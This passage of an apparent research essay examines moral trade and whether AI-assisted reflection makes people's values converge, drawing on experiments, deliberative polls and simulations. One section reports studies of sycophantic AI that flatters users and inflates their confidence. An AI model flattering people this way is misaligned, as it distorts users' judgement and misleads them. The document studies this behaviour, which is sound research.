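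Betting markets could provide evidence from decisions made with real money. *The Moral Limits of Democracy and Partisanship*, a study presented in April 2026, uses a survey experiment and data from the betting site Polymarket to examine when people's political bets reflect a moral boundary and when they reflect biased beliefs.

### Whether people would do what they say

Pelc's high acceptance rates probably overstate how many real deals people would make. Respondents risked no money, and many may never have planned to donate to a political cause. Pelc points out that people with strong views, who were less willing to trade, are also the most likely to donate. A deal also requires both sides to agree, so if 73 percent of people on each side of the abortion debate would accept, about 53 percent of randomly matched pairs would make a deal.

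Surveys might also overstate how often people would refuse, because respondents lose nothing by taking a stand. The business students' behaviour suggests that some people would give way if refusing left them worse off.

Real markets offer little evidence either way. Thousands of people posted offers on the vote-swapping sites of 2000 and 2004, so some voters were willing to trade. The donation-matching site Repledge closed too early to test donors' willingness. Ord suspected it closed because of legal problems, but Pelc reports that regulators eventually approved the site and that it failed for lack of money. Its founder estimated that it would have cost $2 million to run in 2012, mostly for a system to process credit card payments. Pelc thinks a similar site would now cost a fraction of that.

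## Arguments about whether reflection leads to agreement

If everyone who reflected for long enough came to want the same things, they would have little left to trade. Whether this would happen depends on why people disagree now and on whether anything would make their views converge.

### The case for convergence

Many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and should end if AI corrects those errors. *Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom* (McAuliffe and McCullough, 2019) cites research in which differences in intelligence and cognitive reflection explain much of moral disagreement.

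Better thinking might settle the remaining disagreements. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who speculates in *Superintelligence* that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human brain is unsuited to it. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do philosophy. If he is right, centuries of disagreement among philosophers are weak evidence about whether better thinkers would agree.

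In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed building an AI to act on what people would want after improvements like these. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act where these wishes agreed. Agreement would be a matter of degree, and a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent.

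Yudkowsky guesses that people's extrapolated wishes are more likely to agree when the need for something is more obvious. But his proposal doesn't assume they will agree about everything. In a remark quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he says the AI should act only where these wishes cohere and keep options open elsewhere. The proposal describes how to use whatever agreement exists, so it gives no independent reason to expect much agreement.

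### Errors with more than one correction

Correcting an error leads people to agree only if they correct it in the same way. Suppose 100 people all condemn cruelty to dogs but accept pig farming. When an AI points out the conflict, 60 of them turn against pig farming and 40 stop condemning cruelty to dogs. People who used to agree now disagree, and this creates an opportunity for trade, because the 60 could offer the 40 something in return for giving up pork.

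The research that McAuliffe and McCullough cite doesn't rule this out. If people who reflect more tend to hold different views from people who reflect less, reflection may have changed their minds, but education or social background might also explain the difference. Even if reflection did change their minds, that would not show that it leads everyone to the same views.

Greater intelligence may also help less with values than with facts. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why an intelligent AI could have accurate beliefs but alien goals. The AI can correct a false belief when predictions based on it fail, but it has no similar way to correct a goal, and many different sets of goals are consistent. Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning would not apply to people. He calls the idea that most humans would end up with similar values a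 convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Someone who believes in moral truth could reply that bad moral views have implications that their holders can't accept. Philosophers usually argue against each other by pointing out such implications. But a person can respond to an unwelcome implication by giving up the principle or by accepting the implication, and people differ in which they find easier.

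### What past agreement shows

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, and that this is evidence that rational, informed people would agree. Many societies have moved in the same direction on slavery, civil rights and the treatment of women. Forethought notes that most non-democracies now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

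These changes could have happened without anyone discovering a moral truth. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines this possibility in response to Smith. Forethought suggests several explanations. The countries that industrialised first and won the major wars may have spread values they happened to hold. Liberal values may also suit industrial economies, in which case those values might lose their advantage once human labour has no economic value. People also often conform under pressure. For example, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

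The trend is also less clear than it seems. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Norms can become more permissive everywhere without becoming more alike. Countries have moved apart on some questions. When the World Values Survey first covered Australia and Pakistan, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18 percent in Australia and 49 percent in Pakistan.

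People with different moral views can also disagree about whether a change was progress. A total utilitarian, for example, might regret that families have become smaller, because fewer people get to enjoy life. Forethought estimates that the United States would now have more than a billion people if American women had continued to have at least four children on average.

Even if past moral changes were real progress, the same causes may not bring progress on the questions that remain. Oppressed groups often won better treatment by protesting, organising and persuading others. Chickens cannot do this, and neither can people who don't yet exist. Developers could design digital beings that never complain, even if they are treated wrongly. AI might make up for this by arguing on their behalf, but people would still have to want to listen.

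### Agreement about useful things

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought gives this agreement little weight because these things are useful for almost any purpose.

Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. The lines share a stretch of track, where it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes, but later one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but with unlimited power, a utilitarian might fill the universe with pleasure and a believer might fill it with worship.

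People with different ultimate aims can work together on shared tasks, such as curing diseases and ending poverty, without asking for anything in return. They would need to bargain more as they ran out of such tasks, so moral trade could become more important even if nobody's values changed.

### Random walks and a common pull

People have also done very little moral reflection compared with what AI could make possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, imagine two people who set out from the same spot. They must still be close together after each walks 10 metres, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Similarly, people may agree now only because none of them has reflected much.

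The essay summarised in their post describes reflection as at least partly a random walk. A reader who commented on the post analysed a simple version, in which each person's views move in independent random steps. The typical distance between two people's views then grows with the square root of the number of steps, so reflecting 100 times as long leaves them 10 times as far apart.

Even a weak pull towards a shared destination changes this result. Suppose each person moves 1 percent of the remaining way to that destination before each random step. Two people will then typically end up about 10 steps apart, however long they continue. Without the pull, they would typically be about 141 steps apart after 10,000 steps, and still separating. So even a slight systematic tendency for better arguments to win would make a large difference to how far apart people end up.

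The same reader suggests that such a pull could come from the few people who try to find out what is right. Most people follow the ethics of those around them, but these few might gradually bring the others along over generations. Moorhouse replies that this would work only if better views also spread more easily, and some bad ideas might spread more easily than good ones, even among people who reason well. The reader answers that if an idea's truth had no effect on how easily it spread, the truth-seekers would still push views in the right direction.

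AI advisers could also pull people's views in a particular direction, but not necessarily towards the truth. Forethought expects that people might choose advisers with different training and personalities, and might also alter their own minds in different ways. In the random-walk model, each adviser could then pull its users towards different views. If everyone consulted the same adviser, they might agree only because it had influenced them all in the same way. This would remove gains from trade just as agreement on the truth would, but it would give much less reason to think the outcome was good.

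### Free parameters

Forethought doubts that people would converge mainly because ethics has many "free parameters", details that a general theory leaves open. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which of countless possible experiences is best. If they hold some other theory, they may have to agree on what matters besides wellbeing, how to weigh one good against another, and exactly how fast the value of more of a good diminishes as the amount of it grows.

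Small chances of disagreement on individual questions can make full agreement unlikely. If two people had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each of 10 questions, they would have only about a 35 percent chance of agreeing on all 10. With 50 questions, the chance would be about half a percent. These figures assume that the answers are unrelated, but people who agreed on a few deep principles might find that most of the other answers followed.

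Disagreement over details may not matter much, though. If Rebecca thought Christopher's favourite experience was 99 percent as good as hers, they would gain almost nothing from trading. If she thought it was worthless, their values would differ as much as those of two strangers with different religions. Carlsmith raises the second possibility when he asks whether utilitarians might split into groups that each want a slightly different kind of perfect pleasure. But he leaves open how quickly value falls as an ideal changes, and he thinks many people would create a future far better by his standards than an AI that wanted only paperclips would.

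Forethought asks whether most people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, which it thinks would require getting many details right. People can gain from trade with much rougher agreement. In the society of a million people, cooperation brought enormous gains even though each person cared only slightly about the shared good. So even if there are strong arguments against complete convergence, people might still converge enough to make some deals far more valuable.

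### The dilemma of realism and antirealism

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and antirealists deny this. Forethought argues that whichever side is right, convergence, in the sense of most people both accepting the right view and acting on it, is unlikely.

If moral realism is correct, there is a moral truth for people to converge on, but they may not like it. It could seem as strange to people now as the views of a distant civilisation, and it may not require anything they already want. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without feeling some reluctance to do it. If so, people might avoid learning moral truths that would make them give up things they enjoy, as some already avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and not care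 at all, in which case everyone could learn the moral truth without changing how they act.

If antirealism is correct, the gap between morality and motivation is smaller, because morality depends on what people care about. But people care about different things. On the simplest version, an outcome is better for a person if they prefer it. A more sophisticated version uses the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. People's ideal preferences might match if there were one correct way to reflect, but someone who doubts that objective moral truths exist has little reason to believe in an objectively correct way to reflect.

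Antirealists can reply that humans have similar brains, similar emotions and a long history of living in groups. Any group works better if its members don't steal from or kill each other, so groups with different aims might well arrive at similar rules. Forethought accepts that shared human preferences produce some agreement, but doubts that they could settle every detail. It compares agreement on every detail to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. Similar rules combined with different ultimate aims might be especially good for trade, since the parties could trust each other to keep a deal and still have something to exchange.

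Realists can reply that some people already want to do what is right, whatever it turns out to be, and would welcome an uncomfortable truth. And as people get richer, even a weak wish to do good could guide most of their spending once they have bought everything else they want. Current evidence for this is poor. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6 percent of the $800 billion their wealth would earn annually at a 5 percent return.

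Altruists might also gain influence without persuading anyone, by saving more for the future. If they started with 1 percent of all wealth and their share grew 1 percent a year faster than everyone else's, they would own half after about 460 years. Forethought warns that people may make the most important decisions long before then, and that patient people can save for a mistaken cause.

Forethought considers it less likely that humans will converge only with each other, as many people expect, than either that almost nobody will converge or that many humans, aliens and AIs all will. It argues that shared human nature is too weak to settle the details, so anything strong enough to do so, such as the force of the best arguments, would probably affect other minds too. This argument is persuasive for exact agreement, but weaker for the rough agreement that matters to many deals, because shared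 human emotions might be enough to produce that.

### Why one person may have several endpoints

Even one person could reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect. If Victoria asks an AI to help her think about animals, she has to decide what to study first, when to trust her feelings, what counts as a bias and when to stop. If she begins with the lives of individual wild animals, she may decide that suffering is what matters, and later find it callous to defend predators for their beauty. If she begins with ecosystems, she may come to treasure wild species, and later be horrified by proposals to remove predators. She could learn all the same facts in both cases and make no mistake in logic.

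Someone choosing among ways to reflect on her values needs a standard for judging them. Her present preferences may not provide one, since she may be torn between trusting her feelings and trusting theory, or may later decide that she trusted the wrong one. Her future self's approval may not provide one either, because each possible future self may approve of the way of reflecting that produced her. More information won't necessarily help, since facts about predators and prey don't determine how to weigh a species against a suffering animal.

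Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem, using "spread" for when the result of extrapolating someone's wishes is unpredictable and "muddle" for when the wishes contradict each other. He thinks it quite unlikely that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to find. Different starting methods might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard, and he would accept any of them that made the world a good place to live. But if the spread were too great, there would be no answer to what humanity wanted, and the plan would fail.

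A realist would say that at most one of Victoria's endpoints is correct, even if she can't tell which. If there is no moral truth to find, she may at some point have to choose her values, because more reflection won't reveal them. She could commit to some convictions at the start and not let the AI question them, or keep everything open until she has heard more. Waiting makes most sense if she hardly knows what she values. If she already has firm convictions, she could lose something she cares about by following a process that might have led her to different values.

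Agreement between people is harder to reach if each person's reflection could end in several different places. If Victoria had three equally likely endpoints, an identical twin who reflected separately would reach the same one only a third of the time. The twins would start with the same values and have nothing to trade, but one might end up a deep ecologist and the other an animal welfarist, like the two sides in Tomasik's contest. Reflecting together might keep their values closer. Yudkowsky includes shared development in his proposal because people shape each other's values as they grow.

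The different views a person might reach through reflection may also have a lot in common. Victoria might end up an ecologist or a welfarist, but hardly any route would lead her to approve of torturing animals for fun. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future. Reflection might similarly lead people to agree broadly on what to avoid, leaving them to bargain over which future to pursue.

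### Agreeing in belief and agreeing in motivation

People who agree about what is right can still act differently, and whether they need a deal depends on their motivation. Suppose Victoria and Paul both come to believe that his vegetarian diet does 10 units of good and her donation does 8. He still loses 3 units by keeping the diet, and she still loses 4 by donating. The table shows what happens if each is motivated by only part of the good they believe these actions do.

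| Share of the good that moves each of them | What they do without a deal | What a deal adds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Neither acts | No deal possible |
| 25% | Neither acts | 1.5 for Paul and 0.5 for Victoria |
| 40% | Paul gives up meat | Nothing they would both accept |
| 60% | Paul gives up meat and Victoria donates | Nothing |

In the second row, Paul would gain 2.5 and lose 3 if he gave up meat without Victoria donating. If Victoria also donates, he gains a quarter of all 18 units, or 4.5, and comes out 1.5 ahead. Their deal is no longer a moral trade by Ord's definition, because they have the same moral views. It works more like an agreement to fund a moral public good.

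If realism is true and the truth doesn't motivate most people, the few who care about it could pay the rest to act on it. Further persuasion wouldn't help, since everybody would already agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a nearly ideal future would most likely come about in a related way, with some people finding the right moral view, wanting to act on it, and trading with everyone else. They don't expect this to succeed fully. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future at about 5 to 10 percent of the best achievable, assuming humanity survives and leaving aside the risk of futures with vast suffering.

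Other people may share a motivation but hold different beliefs. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher both want to do whatever is best but disagree about guns. They could still redirect their gifts to Oxfam, but they could also pay for research into which of them is right. Both would value that research because each would want to know if they were mistaken. Two people who were each devoted to their own side, regardless of the truth, would not share this reason to fund it.

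## What studies of people, models and AI advisers show

Nobody has yet observed people reflecting for years with the help of advanced AI. The evidence comes from short laboratory experiments, a computer model, weekends of group discussion and brief chats with AI. It suggests that the effect of reflection depends heavily on the question.

### An experiment in which reflection drove choices apart

In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, Kurschilgen (2023) tested how thinking about right and wrong changes the way people share money. The 640 participants were mostly students in Bonn. Half of them were "dictators", who each made 36 choices between two ways of paying themselves and a passive recipient. Option B paid the dictator 10 tokens (worth 10 cents) less than option A, and raised or lowered the recipient's payment by between 12 and 84 tokens.

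Three moral ideals lead to different choices in this game. Efficiency means choosing the largest total payment, and equality means choosing the smallest gap between payments. Maximin, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, means choosing whatever is best for the poorer person. The table shows the largest change that option B could make in each situation, with the dictator's payment first.

| Situation | Option A | Option B | Ideals that favour B |
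|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator is richer, and B helps the recipient | 170 and 70 | 160 and 154 | Efficiency, equality and maximin |
| Dictator is poorer, and B helps the recipient | 110 and 120 | 100 and 204 | Efficiency |
| Dictator is richer, and B harms the recipient | 140 and 130 | 130 and 46 | None |
| Dictator is poorer, and B harms the recipient | 90 and 180 | 80 and 96 | Equality |

Before learning their roles, some participants privately stated which option they found morally right in each of the 36 choices. Those who became dictators then saw their answers on the screen while they made the real choices. They gave up an average of 71 tokens, compared with 37 for dictators who had not done the exercise. Strictly following either efficiency or equality would have meant giving up 180. The choices of dictators who had done the exercise were also 33 percent more polarised, measured by how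 widely dictators differed when they were the poorer person.

Some dictators also saw how earlier dictators had chosen. Majorities between 53 and 99 percent had picked the selfish option, which gave people an excuse to do the same. But this information did not significantly affect selfishness or polarisation. Kurschilgen cautions that so many percentages may have overwhelmed people.

The dictators' moral opinions were further apart than their choices. Kurschilgen classed 47 percent of those who gave opinions as efficiency-minded, 18 percent as egalitarian, 18 percent as followers of maximin and 14 percent as selfish. With real money at stake, the efficiency-minded gave up 96 tokens instead of the 137 their opinions called for, and the egalitarians gave up 66 instead of 129. Both groups kept their ideals but followed them only partly. Much of the extra polarisation in opinions was between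 men, who moved towards efficiency, and women, who moved towards equality.

Kurschilgen had predicted this pattern with a simple model. In it, a person's action is a compromise between the most profitable action *C*, the usual behaviour of their peers *N*, and their own moral ideal *M*. Their dislike of straying from each of these grows with the square of the distance. The best action is then a weighted average, (*pC* + *qN* + *rM*)/(*p* + *q* + *r*), where *p*, *q* and *r* are the weights on profit, peers and the ideal. If two people differ only in their ideals, the distance between their actions is *r*/(*p* + *q* + *r*) times the distance between their ideals.

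Suppose two people's ideals are 100 apart, and each person gives profit a weight of 2, peers a weight of 1 and their ideal a weight of 1. The ideal has a quarter of the total weight, so their actions are 25 apart. If introspection doubles the weight on the ideal, its share rises to two fifths and their actions are 40 apart. Their actions differ more because both have moved away from the self-interest they had in common, even though neither has changed their mind about what is right.

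This kind of divergence has a limit, because giving more weight to ideals can't push people's actions further apart than the ideals are. Reflection could push actions past that limit, or bring them back together, only by changing the ideals. The experiment can't show whether the exercise changed people's ideals, because participants who skipped it never stated theirs. Some dictators may also have wanted to look consistent with the answers on their screens.

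### What the dictators could have traded

The dictators in Kurschilgen's game could not bargain, but the payments show what they might have gained by doing so. Suppose an efficiency-minded dictator and an egalitarian one are paired with different recipients, both richer than they are, and each dictator cares about the result in both pairs. The efficiency-minded dictator can pay 10 tokens to give one recipient another 84, while the egalitarian can pay 10 tokens to take 84 from the other.

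| What the dictators do | Total paid in both pairs | Sum of the two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reflecting, both choose the selfish option | 500 | 100 |
| After reflecting, each follows their own ideal | 480 | 120 |
| After reflecting, they agree to choose the selfish option | 500 | 100 |

When each dictator follows their own ideal, the total falls by 20 and the gaps grow by 20, so the result is worse by both standards. They could undo this by agreeing to leave the recipients alone. Reflection has created a gain from trade, but this deal only returns the dictators to the outcome they had when they acted selfishly. They could do better by spending the 20 tokens they save on poorer recipients, which is good by both standards, much as Rebecca and Christopher send their money to Oxfam.

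Reflection of this kind makes the ability to strike deals more valuable, because people care more about their ideals and their ideals conflict. It might also make people less willing to bargain, but the experiment did not test this.

### A choice with one fair answer

Reflection doesn't have to polarise people when only one option seems fair. In *Risk-taking for others* (2022), 412 students in Pisa chose between two lotteries that paid both them and a stranger. The fair lottery gave the chooser €6 for certain and the stranger a five in six chance of €6. The unfair one gave the chooser a one in six chance of €16 and otherwise €6, but gave the stranger only a one in six chance of €6.

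Half of those who decided soon after reading the instructions chose the unfair lottery, compared with 36 percent of those who first thought in silence for four minutes and 26 percent of those who first discussed the choice with one or two others for four minutes. The drop from 50 to 26 percent was clear, but the differences between the silent group and each of the other two could have been due to chance.

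Discussion also made people expect better behaviour from others. On average, they guessed that 44 percent of the people in another room would choose unfairly, compared with 55 percent after silent thought. This could help moral trade, because people who expect others to behave well are less afraid that a trading partner will cheat. But it could also hurt, because they have more reason to suspect that the partner would have done the right thing without a deal, which weakens counterfactual trust.

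### How the question steers the answer

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, found that an exercise based on Rawls's veil of ignorance moved people's judgements towards the greater good. The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. In one of the study's dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want for themselves. Pushing would give them a five in six chance of surviving, compared with one in six otherwise. They then judged the original dilemma, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had not done the exercise.

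Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, in judgements about self-driving cars and in a real donation. Marketplace's *Want to be fair? Try ignorance* (2020) describes a choice between giving $200 to a charity that could cure two people of blindness in India or to an American charity. People were more likely to choose the more effective charity after the exercise. The results depended on impartial thinking, and neither thinking about probabilities nor taking other people's perspectives could explain them alone.

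Kurschilgen's participants also reflected before they knew their roles, yet their judgements made their choices diverge. This is probably because Kurschilgen asked what was morally right, which left people free to apply their own ideals. Huang and colleagues instead asked what people would want for themselves if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, a question with only one answer for someone who just wants to survive.

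The same question would have favoured one side in Kurschilgen's game. Someone equally likely to be the dictator or the recipient would expect 152 tokens from payments of 100 and 204, and 115 from payments of 110 and 120. In the other choice, they would expect 88 from payments of 80 and 96, and 135 from payments of 90 and 180. Someone who cared only about the average would choose the more efficient option both times, while someone who mainly feared ending up with the smaller payment would choose option A both times. Neither would destroy the recipient's money for the sake of equality.

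An AI adviser that put this question to everyone might therefore make people's views converge, and shrink the gains from trade, without correcting anyone's mistake. An egalitarian who considers the question a fair test of her views has reason to welcome the result. But if she thinks equality matters even when a self-interested person behind the veil would give it up, the AI has steered her towards a conclusion that was built into the question.

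### Ten reflective agents that never talk

Philosophers often describe good moral reasoning as a search for reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's general principles fit their judgements about particular cases. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a computer model to find out when different people would reach the same equilibrium.

Each case in the model is a list of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle has a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features on which another case can differ and still fall under the principle. Victoria, for example, might begin with the principle that it is wrong to kill any animal that resembles a dog in at least four out of five ways, such as feeling pain or living in groups.

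The simulated people, called agents, consider one case at a time. Some cases come with an intuition about whether the principle should cover them. If the intuition fits the principle, the agent settles the case and never reopens it. If the two conflict, the agent can suppress the intuition, change the tolerance, change the central case or postpone the decision. An agent that returns to a postponed case ignores the intuition, so every agent must eventually reach an equilibrium.

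A single conflict between a principle and an intuition can greatly change which cases the principle covers. A principle that allows one mismatch with its central case covers 6 of the 32 cases. Suppose the first case an agent considers has two mismatches but intuitively belongs. If the agent suppresses the intuition, its principle still covers the same 6 cases. If it raises the tolerance to two mismatches, the principle covers 16. If it moves the central case one step closer to the new case, the principle still covers 6 cases, but only 2 of the original ones.

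Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with groups of ten agents that did not communicate. Agents that started with different principles failed to converge on even a handful of equilibria. Sharing a starting principle helped most, and agents converged most when they also considered the cases in the same order, ranked the features in the same order of importance, had the same number of intuitions and tended to resolve conflicts in the same way. Agents that usually changed their tolerance ended up with fewer equilibria than agents that usually changed their central case, because a tolerance can only go up or down. But even agents with much in common could diverge, and their final principles were often far apart.

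More intuitions led to more divergence, because each conflict gives two agents another chance to respond differently. This is a problem for the idea that AI will bring people together by showing them more test cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also built a pattern into the intuitions, so that cases had to share a certain feature to seem acceptable, but this reduced divergence only when intuitions were rare.

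A shared AI adviser could provide several of the conditions that limited divergence in the model. It could show everyone the same cases in the same order and draw their attention to the same features. People who began with similar principles would then be more likely to reach the same views, leaving them less to trade, but those views might depend on the order in which the adviser presented the cases.

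The model is a limited guide to reflection with AI. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents that talked to each other would agree more quickly and reliably. The agents also consider cases one by one, so the results may not apply to an advanced AI if it considers them all together. The model records which cases an agent accepts but not how much the agent cares about them, so it can't show how large the gains from trade would be.

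### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Discussion can help people understand a disagreement without ending it. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) analysed nine Deliberative Polls covering 13 issues, including how to supply electricity in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants ranked the options before and after the weekend.

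The researchers examined whether people came to share a first choice and whether they came to see the options as lying along a single line. Energy sources, for example, might run from coal, which is cheap and dirty, through gas to wind, which is cleaner but more expensive. People who see the options this way can still disagree about which is best, but none of them will rank gas last, because it lies between the other two. Rankings that fit a shared line are called single-peaked.

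The largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same line rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on the issues that had received the least public attention, and hardly changed on the three most familiar ones. Agreement on first choices increased on only four of the 13 issues, and fell slightly on average. As List and colleagues put it, participants came to "agree about what they are disagreeing about". The share whose rankings fit the same line rose by 15 points among those who knew the most at the end, and by 5 among the rest, so learning probably explains at least part of the change.

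Placing options on a shared line makes a compromise easier to find, but the compromise may not be worth making. Suppose a supporter of wind and a supporter of coal each have an even chance of getting their way, and each scores winning at 1 and losing at 0. Both would gain from agreeing on gas only if both valued it at more than 0.5, but they could both rank it second and value it at just 0.3. Their rankings of energy options also don't show whether either would give way on energy in return for something else. If discussion led people to put every issue on the same line, it could cause the dimensional collapse that Pelc describes, in which opponents have fewer issues to trade.

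*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) compared agreement about reasons with agreement about policies in 19 forums. Participants responded to a few dozen statements about an issue and ranked the policy options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculated how similar their views of the issue were and how similar their rankings were. A group scored well if its members disagreed about policy only as much as they disagreed about the underlying considerations, so even a deeply divided group could score well. Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums.

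One of these forums discussed a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. At first, its 12 members agreed much more about the considerations than about what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the mismatch to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. By the end, the members largely agreed about the road too. The group's score rose from −0.07, about what random answers would produce, to 0.49.

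An estimate of the gains from trade made before that discussion would probably have been too high. Two members who seemed to want opposite things might have bargained over how much of the road to keep, when talking would have shown them that they wanted much the same thing. If their underlying values had really differed, better reasoning would have clarified the source of the disagreement without ending it. The two sets of studies provide better evidence that discussion clarifies disagreements than that it ends them.

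Niemeyer and colleagues found that activities to build trust and agree on ground rules made the biggest difference to how well groups reasoned. Without these activities, groups could reason worse about complex issues when they had the prospect of directly influencing policy. People who reflect while negotiating a deal may also reason worse, since they have a reason to favour arguments that improve their terms. That would be a reason to reflect before negotiating, although waiting can also destroy deals that depend on uncertainty.

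### AI that flatters its users

A sycophantic AI agrees with its users and praises them, whether or not they deserve it. Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that this makes people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites this work, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites it as evidence that flattery increases confidence.

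An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) complicates this conclusion. It compared people who discussed a decision with an ordinary chatbot, people who used a more sycophantic version, and a control group. Even the ordinary chatbot tended to flatter people and give them reasons for what they were already inclined to do. The experiment found depolarising effects, although taking such responses at face value might make someone more extreme. People may discount praise that comes too easily, or a flattering chatbot may still mention something they had overlooked.

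The effect of flattery on trade depends on what it exaggerates. The conservative and the liberal who disagreed about a tax and a wetland could each gain 8 by conceding an issue worth 2 to secure one worth 10. If an AI persuaded both that their main concern was worth 20, each would expect to gain 18, although the swap would still be worth only 8 by their original values. If it persuaded them that both issues were worth 10, neither would expect to gain from the swap. The students who prepared with Bergen and Kraus's AI mediator moved slightly toward valuing their issues equally.

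Flattery could also add to the overconfidence that keeps rivals from compromising. Confidence in a moral view could likewise make people less willing to consider any concession.

None of these experiments on flattery tested whether people who use the same AI become more alike. Li and colleagues found that discussion narrowed gaps most in groups whose members had reflected with the same chatbot. But the chatbot asked everyone similar questions, so the result could come from either better thinking or a shared way of framing the issue.

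### From minutes to years

Most of these studies gave people very little time to reflect.

| Study | People | Time | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurschilgen | 640 students | About 20 minutes in the laboratory | Choices about dividing money |
| *Risk-taking for others* | 412 students, and 112 more in later sessions | 4 minutes of thought or discussion | Choices between fair and unfair lotteries, and expectations of others |
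| List and colleagues | Random samples in nine polls | A weekend | Rankings of policies and goals |
| *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* | 557 adults recruited online | 5.4 minutes for the median participant | Discovery of a hidden rule, and confidence |

Kurschilgen recorded people's choices within minutes of their introspection, and List and colleagues interviewed people again at the end of the weekend. Neither study shows how long the changes lasted.

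The effect could also reverse over time. In the example based on Kurschilgen's model, two people's ideals are 100 apart, and a little introspection moves their actions from 25 to 40 apart. If years of reflection then brought their ideals within 20 of each other, their actions would be at most 20 apart, even if they followed their ideals completely. A 20-minute experiment would have recorded only the divergence. People might also agree after a short exercise and then diverge as they meet new cases, as the agents in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model did.

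None of the studies in the table measured trade. Other researchers have measured joint gains from AI mediation, and Pelc measured people's willingness to accept moral trades, but neither kind of study tracked how reflection changed participants' moral values.

Researchers could fill this gap by adapting Kurschilgen's game. They could record everyone's ideals at the start, ask some participants to reflect with an AI for several weeks, and then let pairs of dictators bargain over their choices. Kurschilgen mentions a related method from Gächter and Riedl (2005), who asked negotiators to judge a situation as a neutral arbitrator would before bargaining. Giving participants different AI advisers would help separate the effect of reflection from the influence of a particular model. The researchers could calculate the gains by comparing each pair's bargain with what the two would have done on their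 own. They could score both results by participants' ideals at the start and again by their ideals at the end, to see whether reflection had changed the outcome or only the standard for judging it.
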